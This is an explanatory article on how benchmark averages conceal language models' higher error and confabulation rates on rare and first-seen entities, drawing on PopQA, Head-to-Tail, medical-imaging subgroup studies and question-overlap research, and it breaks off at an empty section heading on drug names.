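# Rare and first-seen entities: the factual errors that average benchmark accuracy hides

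## What a benchmark average measures and what it can hide

Language models tend to answer questions about famous people, places and works correctly but make more mistakes about obscure ones. Developers usually report a model's factual accuracy as one percentage over a whole test. That percentage can stay high, or even rise, while the model gets worse on the obscure questions. Invented answers and responses of "I don't know" also lower it equally.

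### What a model learns and how a benchmark tests it

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product of this prediction. For example, it can learn to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but only from documents that state or imply that fact.

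A question's *entity* is the particular person, place, organisation, work, substance or event it is about. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that developers use to compare models. Many factual benchmarks consist of *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer from memory, without search or supplied documents. PopQA, a common one, covers about 11,000 entities of varying fame. One of its questions is which TV network *Funny or Die Presents* airs on. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) used PopQA to test small models.

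A model can answer such a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or give an *abstention*, saying that it does not know or declining to give the fact. A *confabulation*, which many sources call a "hallucination", is a specific, confident and false answer from a model that lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. *Aggregate accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam across many subjects, when *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presented a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam.

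### Why most entities are rare

Writers mention a few entities constantly and most entities almost never. Zipf's law describes this pattern for words. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) states the law as a word's frequency being inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because frequencies fall off slowly, leaving many rare items. If a million entities followed the law exactly, the thousand most mentioned would account for 52% of all mentions, and the least mentioned half million for under 5%.

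Real training text is similarly imbalanced. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the publicly available training text of OLMo-2. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million, and Luxembourg, though well known, 6.8 million. Other kinds of entities also vary widely in frequency. Gottesman and colleagues annotated mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia and classed 99.7% of those entities as medium or low frequency.

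This skew affects a model's answers. Chan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on natural text mixed with synthetic examples of a comparison task, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country they had seen more often. When the researchers evened out how often each country was mentioned, that habit weakened and the models learned the real comparison sooner. Under the natural skew, some of the habit persisted late into training, with accuracy still higher on pairs where the correct answer was also the more frequent country. Because these were tiny models choosing between two named options, the experiment is good evidence for a mechanism but weak evidence about error rates in models that people use.

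### The average as a weighted mean

A tester can divide a benchmark's questions into *strata*, groups defined in advance, for example by the popularity of the entity (with page views, say, as the measure). The usual division is into head, torso and tail: the most popular, the middling and the least popular entities in a ranked collection. If stratum *k* holds a share *w_k* of the questions, and the model answers a share *a_k* of those correctly, then aggregate accuracy is

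*A* = Σ *w_k* *a_k*, where the weights *w_k* add up to 1.

Take a test with 900 questions about head entities and 100 about tail entities, and two versions of a model.

| | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy | Aggregate accuracy | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| New version | 97% | 25% | 89.8% | 61% |

The new version gains 2 points on the head, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points to the total score. It loses 15 points on the tail, which subtracts 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points. The total therefore rises by 0.3 points despite the large drop in tail accuracy. Tail questions make up a tenth of the test but 60 of the old version's 105 errors and 75 of the new version's 102.

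Readers cannot calculate accuracy on tail questions from the aggregate score alone. A model could score 89.5% on this test by missing every tail question and getting 99.4% of head questions right, or by getting every tail question and 88.3% of head questions right.

Equal weights reverse the ranking of the two versions, but a 50–50 split is no more natural than 90–10, because the right weights depend on what the figure is for. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this point from traditional software engineering and argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. On that view, a benchmark score helps support a reliability claim when the benchmark's scope and sampling match the intended use, or when a justified argument connects the two. In the example, the new version is less accurate for any group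 of users with more than about 12% of their questions in the tail.

An average can also understate how much a model knows about common facts. PopQA consists mostly of questions about little-known facts, and small models score poorly on it. Gottesman and colleagues report 7.4% for their own model and 13.9% for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text, the same models reach 66% and 74%.

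### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Radiologists described this problem before it became a common complaint about language models. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named it hidden stratification. Developers train and test image classifiers on coarse labels such as "lung cancer". Each label covers several unlabelled subsets of cases that look different and matter differently to patients, and the larger subsets dominate the score.

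Their clearest experiment concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and an existing neural network that reproduced a well-known result on those images. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

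The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictive value, the share of the network's positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. A patient with a drain already has a doctor's attention, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a hospital most needs help with the cases the network detected less well.

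Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name low prevalence as one of four causes of poor performance on a subset, along with poor labels, subtle visual features and misleading correlates like the drain. Their hip-fracture data fit the rarity explanation fairly well. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases, and the network caught 91.1% of them against 98.1% of fractures overall, so they accounted for about seven of the twelve or so it missed. Subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still, at 5%, but the network caught 95.7% of them, though there were only 29 cases. In a collection of limb X-rays, the pattern was reversed. Images with metal hardware were 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, while those with degenerative joint disease were 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. Testers who group cases by frequency alone may therefore miss the subsets on which a model does worst.

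Later imaging research has repeatedly encountered that difficulty. Splitting test data by recorded attributes is still the standard approach, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), and it misses any cause of failure that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information available to developers. Even so, subgroup results are now normally expected in medicine. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US drug and device regulator.

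In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) apply the idea to language models, with entity frequency as one of the properties to break down results by. They add that industry leaderboards rarely publish such a breakdown.

### Systematic failure, scattered error and inconsistency

A breakdown by stratum is useful only if errors are concentrated in particular strata. Errors are *systematic* when they can be predicted from some property of the case that a tester could know before seeing the answer, and *scattered* when there is no such property. In the worked example, the old version made 105 errors, 60 of them on the hundred tail questions. If the errors had been scattered, the tail questions would have contained ten or eleven of them, and the average would have described head and tail equally well.

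Finding the property that predicts failure takes some care. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities that involved architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Race and density, which many people would have guessed first, had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

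Averages also hide inconsistent answers to easy questions. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A family counts under the strict score only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single tries, but averaged 85.8% under the strict score, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

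Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% does not estimate how well models answer everyday questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on the exam in a single attempt.

The errors also cluster in a minority of families. If a model with 97% accuracy erred independently on every try, it would get all 16 tries right in about 61% of families (0.97 to the power 16). The leading models did so in about 86%. Failures of visual perception, which made up 73% of all wrong answers, explain much of the clustering.

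The exam differs from the problem of rare entities because the picture contains everything a model needs to count the mugs, so a failure cannot come from a fact missing from the training text. Repeating the question exposes the weakness. Repetition may not expose an error about an obscure village, because a model can give the same false founding date sixteen times in a row. To catch that error, a tester needs questions about obscure villages and a separate score for them.

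### The argument in four premises

The claim that average accuracy conceals a safety problem with rare entities rests on four premises, any of which could be false:

1. Error rises with rarity.
2. Rare cases are a small share of test questions.
3. Scores pool false answers with abstentions.
4. Rare cases matter, because users ask about them often enough or because mistakes about them do enough harm.

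If all four hold, a model can get an excellent score and still often give false answers to questions where errors do harm. If error does not rise with rarity, the score on rare entities will be close to the average, and popularity is the wrong property to group questions by.

The premise that test questions mostly cover well-known facts is only partly supported. Badhe and colleagues argue that MMLU and BIG-bench, another large test suite, lean heavily towards such facts because their makers often drew on human exams and Wikipedia-based trivia. They infer this from how people gathered the questions, but a count of the entities in the questions would be stronger evidence. The premise is clearly false of PopQA, whose low scores reveal models' weakness on rare entities.

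Many benchmarks count an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited examples, including Humanity's Last Exam, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found right-or-wrong grading in the vast majority of the popular evaluations it examined. An experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) illustrates what such grading can hide. Researchers retrained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that valued explicitly admitting uncertainty as much as answering correctly. The retrained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show a small decline even though the model had stopped giving most of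 its false answers. Scores that penalise false answers avoid this problem, but the best-known benchmarks seldom use them.

The premise about use and harm matters most to a safety argument, but so far it rests more on examples than on measurement. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could rely on a rough rule in medicine that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. Facts in general follow no such rule, and a wrong birthplace for a minor footballer harms almost nobody. Badhe and colleagues point to areas where errors are more clearly harmful, such as rare diseases and local statutes, and to lawyers who faced sanctions after filing citations that a model had made up. Even a small difference in harm between tail and head errors may be enough for concern, though. In the worked example, if users' questions split 90 to 10 as the test does, the new version causes more total harm than the old one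 once a tail error does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a head error.

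## What makes an entity rare, and how accuracy changes with rarity

Testing whether error rises with rarity requires a measure of rarity. An entity is *rare* for a given model if few documents in the model's training text mention it. The entity count, *n(e)*, is the number of training documents that mention the entity *e*. The pair count, *n(e, a)*, is the number that mention both *e* and the answer *a* to a question about it. For a question about Dante's birthplace, *n(e)* counts every document that mentions Dante, while *n(e, a)* counts only those that also mention Florence. The pair count can never exceed the entity count and is often far smaller. It is also more relevant, because a model can learn that Dante was born in Florence only from text that connects the two.

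### Measuring rarity

Counting pairs takes a lot of computation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software that recognises mentions of known entities over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The resulting counts are rough. When the team read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help.

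When a developer keeps its training text private, outsiders cannot count how often an entity appears in it. They can use a public collection as a fair substitute if the private text also comes mostly from the web. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public collections. The order was nearly the same in all five, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 means an identical order).

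Most testers use stand-ins that are easier to obtain. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, used the monthly page views of the entity's Wikipedia article. Page views change over time, and they measure how much people read about an entity, which may differ from how much people write about it. Another stand-in is the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Each statement records a fact, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing", so the count shows how much volunteers have recorded about the entity.

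A tester also has to decide where the tail begins. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranks entities by a popularity score and splits them into three groups that each account for a third of the total score. The most popular group is the head, the next is the torso and the last is the tail. For example, if twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, the total is 24, so the top entity alone is the head, the next three are the torso and the last eight are the tail.

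*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked the entities in each category by their number of Wikidata statements and set the cut-off at the top fifth, which holds about 80% of all statements. To narrow the tail, it picked entities below the cut-off that had a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish. London falls in the head and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail.

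These rules can classify the same entity in opposite ways. When Sun and colleagues ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by number of user votes, 767 titles made up the head, 4,113 the torso and 7.5 million the tail. A film ranked 5,000th is in the top 0.07% but is in their tail. A top-fifth rule would put it in the head, along with about 1.5 million other titles. Tail results from one benchmark therefore provide little information about the tail of another.

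The choice of stand-in matters just as much. IMDb has no votes for people, so for the Head-to-Tail data, Sun and colleagues gave each person the total votes of the titles that person is known for. Debbi Datz-Pyle is known for *The Matrix*, and the film's many votes put a question about the year of her death among the most popular tenth of head questions. GPT-4 replied that the year was unknown. If few training documents mention her, a count of those documents would put her in the tail, and a count of documents that mention both her name and the year of her death would be lower still. Page views could rank her only if Wikipedia had an article about her, and a Wikidata count would depend on how much volunteers had entered about her.

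### Early evidence that accuracy falls with rarity

Kandpal and colleagues plotted accuracy against the pair count for several families of models. They used two sets of closed-book questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google). One of the families was BLOOM, an open model whose largest version has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On TriviaQA, that version's accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% for those with about 10,000. The other families showed the same trend. The researchers discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a zero usually meant that the software had failed to recognise a name, so the curve covers rare facts but not absent ones.

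A correlation like this could arise if rare facts were harder for some unrelated reason. To check, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each tenfold band of document counts and deleted every relevant document they could identify, which removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on the rest. It did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but the deletions made little difference on questions that had originally had few, where both models did badly.

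This is good evidence that training on relevant documents makes models more accurate on common facts, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The experiment cut the number of documents about each common fact from thousands to practically none. It did not test a cut to ten documents, or whether adding documents about rare facts would raise accuracy.

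PopQA made it possible to test the effect of popularity on accuracy without access to the training text. Mallen and colleagues turned random Wikidata statements into about 14,000 questions, using a fixed template for each of 16 types of fact, such as occupation, director or capital. The best of the ten models they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered about 35% correctly. It answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities correctly, which implies roughly 40% on the rest. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views was about 0.4 for that model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, since accuracy has less room to vary with popularity when a model gets few questions right overall.

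How accuracy changed with popularity depended on the type of fact. It rose for questions about film directors but showed no trend for questions about which country a place is in. Models can often guess a country from the sound of a name, so they scored well on places they had probably never learned about. For questions with few possible answers, they tended to give the most common one, such as red for a colour. When such guesses are right, they hide gaps in the models' knowledge, especially about rare entities.

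Sun and colleagues built a larger test of 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. Each template had equal numbers of head, torso and tail questions, so a lower score on the tail could not be due to it having more questions of a difficult type. GPT-4 answered 31% of all questions correctly, with 40% for the head, 33% for the torso and 19% for the tail. Accuracy fell most for films, from 59% for the head to 11% for the tail. Popularity was relative to the subject. GPT-4 got only 16% of even the head questions about academic research right, presumably because a leading scholar or journal is still obscure compared with a leading film.

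These studies also support the premise that benchmark questions are mostly about well-known facts. The evidence on MMLU and BIG-bench was indirect, but these studies measured it for two other widely used tests. By counting documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA questions are often about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues found that popular entities dominate Natural Questions.

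### What later models do

All the models in those experiments are old, so GPT-4's 31% is weak evidence about a frontier model in late 2026. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) provides the closest comparison across generations, using an open-ended test. The test gives each model an entity's name and asks for every fact it can provide, as a list of short statements. A second model then compares the list with reference statements from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the references support. *Recall* is the share of the reference statements that the model's list covers. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

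On 200 randomly chosen entities, F1 rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but not steadily. GPT-5 scored 0.23, GPT-5.1 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.2 fell back to 0.28. Precision stayed between 60% and 86% throughout, so most of the change in F1 came from how much each model listed. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine models tested, at 86%, but a recall of only 17%.

Most of the entities in this test are fairly obscure, with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements each, which suggests that the gains extend well beyond celebrities. The test excludes the most obscure entities, however, because Giordano and Razniewski kept only entities with at least ten statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. Recent models confabulate even about entities that meet these criteria. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 credited the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff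 and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference material contradicted both claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly gave the architect, address and year of construction.

Small models still do badly on obscure entities, as Qwen3-8B's PopQA results before its retraining showed.

### More recall and less precision for popular entities

In June 2026 Giordano and Razniewski used the same method to compare entities of different popularity, measured by how many Wikidata statements each entity has. They sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity levels and checked 500 of each model's statements per level.

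| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

As expected, DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model, recalled more about popular entities, and a larger share of what it listed had support. GPT-5.4 also recalled more about popular entities, but a smaller share of what it listed had support. Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% at every level of popularity.

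GPT-5.4's precision fell by seven points, which is only just more than chance would explain, since the margin of error with 500 statements per stratum is about six points either way. The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 made more false statements, because many of the statements that the references neither supported nor contradicted may be true. In the main test of 20 models, the judging model found that the references contradicted 7% of statements and left another 44% undecided. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5% and 28%. Twenty web pages contained, on average, only 41% of the information in 200 pages, and the pages collected probably miss more of the truth about a famous entity. Incomplete references cannot be the whole explanation, however, because DeepSeek's precision rose against the same references.

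The instructions may account for some of the rest. They said that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only five or ten. When Giordano and Razniewski varied those numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's precision fell from about 66% with the shortest lists to between 52% and 55% with the longer ones. A long list about a famous person includes facts the model is less confident about. The instructions also told the models to return an empty list for a subject they did not know. Empty lists add no statements to the precision calculation, so GPT-5.4's precision on obscure entities could stay high if it returned empty lists for those it had the least information about.

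### Invented medical codes

A study of hospital records seems to contradict the premise most directly. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could supply the codes for marked phrases in discharge summaries. The codes came from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of numbered clinical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models produced were invented, meaning that they do not exist in the March 2025 US edition.

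How often a concept occurs was barely correlated (−0.04) with how often the models invented a code for it. With thousands of concepts, that correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, which measures how often doctors write about a concept. But a model needs training documents that print the concept beside its code, and their frequency can be very different. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. Clinicians write these constantly but have no reason to add the SNOMED CT code. In the notation above, *n(e)* is large and *n(e, a)* may be close to zero.

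The measure of error is also narrow, because it counts invented codes but not real codes for the wrong concept. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference code for 45% of the phrases and invented a code for 14%, so for the remaining 41% it gave a real code that differed from the reference. The −0.04 figure does not measure whether these mismatches become more common as concepts become rarer. Some of them may not be mistakes, since part of the reference labels came from a competing coding system sold by the researchers' employer.

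The choice of statistic may also matter. Born and colleagues describe correlating raw frequency, whereas Mallen and colleagues used the logarithm of page views. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very common concepts dominate an ordinary correlation, so it can fail to show a difference between concepts that occur once and concepts that occur fifty times.

A different measure shows a faint sign of a rarity effect. The models invented slightly more codes for concepts deeper in the catalogue's hierarchy, which are more specific (a correlation of 0.09). Born and colleagues suggest that general codes appear more often in training text, which is a reasonable guess.

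### Famous and obscure scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a famous name leads models to choose the wrong answer. They paired scientists who had similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between the two names. In one illustration, the physicist described did not formulate special relativity, so the answer is Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein. Four models at two levels of reasoning effort answered between 2.5% and 37% of the 2,925 questions incorrectly.

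The models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fame misled them. GPT-5.2 at high effort chose wrongly in 8.2% of those cases and in 13.5% of the others, and all eight model settings showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues, who measured fame from Wikipedia page views, article length and number of external links, concluded that fame alone does not explain the errors.

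That conclusion is compatible with the premise about rarity and gives it some support. The deciding fact is about the scientist it rules out, and a model is more likely to know that fact and eliminate the name if the scientist is famous. Questions in which at least one scientist ranked in the top 1% for fame were also easier in every setting. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 28% of those wrong, compared with 38% of the others. Chan and colleagues did find that models favoured whichever of two countries was mentioned more often, but the models were tiny and the effect was strongest early in training.

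Ignorance explains only some of the errors. The researchers also asked about each relevant fact separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, and 61% of its wrong choices came from those pairs. A count of training documents for either scientist would not have predicted those errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. The forced choice between two names also differs from an ordinary question, where a model can name anyone or abstain.

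### Which frequency, and which error

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in how they measure frequency and error. Entity frequency works as a stand-in for fact frequency only because the two usually rise together. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking only at questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Within that group, the number of documents that mentioned the entity no longer predicted accuracy. A fact can therefore be rare for a model even when the entity is famous. For example, when asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, GPT-4 named Balliol, another Oxford college. The answer in the Head-to-Tail data is Churchill College, Cambridge. Many documents mention Trinity, but few are likely to mention it with Churchill.

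The frequency of a *type* of fact seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues regrouped their general-knowledge questions by how often the database records each attribute and found no consistent pattern. GPT-4 did somewhat better on common attributes, while ChatGPT did somewhat worse on them.

Measuring error needs the same care. Sun and colleagues gave their models the option to reply "unsure", so each response was correct, wholly or partly false, or an abstention.

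| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: false | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: abstained | 36.3% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4: false, as a share of answers given | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B): correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B): false | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B): abstained | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B): false, as a share of answers given | 65% | 71% | 86% |

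GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both less accurate on tail entities than on head entities, and a larger share of the answers they did give were false. As a share of all questions, false answers fell for GPT-4 but rose for Llama 2.

Let *m* be the share of questions on which a model abstains and *c* the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Then

accuracy = (1 − *m*) × *c*

false answers per question = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *c*)

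As entities become rarer, *c* falls and *m* usually rises. Both changes reduce accuracy, but the fall in *c* increases the number of false answers while the rise in *m* reduces it. The net effect depends on how readily the model abstains. GPT-4's abstention rate rose by 29 points from head to tail entities, enough to outweigh its lower success rate, so it gave fewer false answers. Llama 2's abstention rate rose by only two points.

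Accuracy therefore generally falls as entities become rarer, and in these data the share of given answers that are false rises. The number of false answers per question does not always rise. A definite answer from GPT-4 about a tail film is more likely to be false than one about a popular film, even though GPT-4 gives slightly fewer false answers per question about tail films.

In an open-ended test, the model chooses what to assert, and precision is the share of those claims that are correct. The last row for each model in the table is also a share of volunteered claims, but there a fixed question forces the model to address a particular fact or abstain. A model that lists only its safest facts about an obscure painter can have high precision and still fail most direct questions about that painter.

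### Harder questions, namesakes and faulty reference answers

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare entities are harder for reasons unrelated to training text, and found that they seem to be easier. For part of Natural Questions, five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. People did best on questions with few relevant documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same trend. The researchers suggest that questions about rare entities tend to be simpler and that the articles are shorter. This difference in difficulty would make the measured effect of rarity too small.

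Unfamiliar names may themselves still cause some difficulty. Draetta and colleagues gave small open models a few Wikidata statements and asked for a sentence expressing them, so the models didn't have to recall any facts. When outputs were scored on similarity of meaning to a reference sentence, the larger models did better with well-known entities in seven of nine comparisons, but the gaps were only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Scores based on matching words were sometimes higher for the rare entities. If unfamiliar names explained much of the fall in closed-book accuracy, the difference here should have been clearer.

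Shared names are a bigger problem. An obscure person is likely to share a name with someone better known, and PopQA's birthplace question identifies the person only by name. The test marks a model wrong for giving the better-known person's birthplace, even though that answers a reasonable reading of the question. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by adding details such as a book's year of publication. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. This was a real error because the question included the year, and the rarity of Woods's book made it more likely. Giordano and Razniewski used a model to screen out entities with ambiguous names, which makes scores fairer but removes some of the cases in which users might get a false answer.

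Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete, and there is good reason to expect more faults for rare entities. Fewer volunteers check an obscure entry, and PopQA accepts only the answers that Wikidata lists, so a true answer that nobody has recorded counts as an error. There is little direct evidence that the problem is worse for rare entities. Draetta and colleagues had native speakers turn 689 sets of Wikidata statements into sentences and check one another's work. In the process, 73 sets (11%) were dropped. Annotators could skip a set that looked incorrect or incomplete, but the researchers did not report the losses separately for rare and well-known entities. Famous entities also have faulty references. For example, "Italy" is an accepted answer to the question of which city Dante came from.

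Wrong reference answers cannot explain the gaps in the older studies. If a share *f* of reference answers is wrong and the model gets no credit on those questions, measured accuracy is true accuracy multiplied by (1 − *f*). GPT-3 scored 19% on the least popular PopQA questions. For its true accuracy to be 40%, more than half of the reference answers would have to be wrong. For a strong model, however, a few wrong references could explain the gap. If a model scored 97% on head questions and 90% on tail questions, errors in just 7% of the tail references could produce the entire difference.

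## What counts as a first-seen case, and how it differs from a rare one

A rare entity appears in at least one training document, so a model may have learned something about it. In a *first-seen case*, either no training document mentions the entity, so *n(e)* is zero, or some mention it but never with the answer to the question, so *n(e, a)* is zero.

First-seen cases come in four kinds, and the right response depends on the kind.

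| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the training text | Rosen Zhelyazkov becoming prime minister of Bulgaria in January 2025, for a model trained on earlier text | Search for it, or explain that it may have happened after the training text ends |
| Real, but never mentioned in the training text | A village choir that no website has written about | Give no details, and do not deny that the choir exists |
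| Invented | Mount Everbriar, a fictional peak | Report having no record of it, and suggest that it may not exist |
| Known, but under an unfamiliar name | Ibuprofen under a little-known brand name | Work out what the name refers to and answer the question |

In the first three cases the model has no relevant information, and it often cannot tell which one applies. "I have no information about this" is an acceptable reply to all three, while "this does not exist" is correct only for the invented peak. A date in the question can help. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) builds training examples around imaginary future events and a stated cutoff of December 2035. The preferred reply is that there is no record of the event if it is unrecorded and dated before the cutoff, or that it falls after the cutoff if it is dated 2036 or later.

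Abstaining on the ibuprofen question is a failure, because the model can provide the information the user needs. But if the brand name is entirely new to the model and nothing else in the question identifies the drug, the model should ask what the product contains.

Real but unmentioned entities are the hardest kind to test because testers usually find entities on the web, where most training text also comes from. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the other three kinds.

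### Repeated and new test questions

Early work on novelty compared test questions with the thousands of sample questions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune a model (train it further). Both sets came from the same collection. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked three such collections and found that between 28% and 34% of the test questions paraphrased a sample question. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matched a sample question that had "does" in place of "plays". Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also appeared among the sample answers.

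The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions for two closed-book models, T5-11B and BART, and for Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages before answering.

| | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in samples | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |

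Repeated questions made up about a third of the test and contributed about 25 of T5-11B's 36.6 points. A program that looked up the most similar sample question and returned its answer scored 26.7%, slightly more than BART.

However, most of these new questions were not first-seen cases. T5 and BART had trained on large collections of general text, and the answers missing from the samples included Queen Victoria, who appears often in such text. Lewis and colleagues also expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be scarcer in the new-answer group, so rarity may explain part of the fall to 9.4%. Because a question can be new relative to one body of text but not another, calling a test question "unseen" means little unless the tester specifies which text they checked.

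### Known drugs under other names

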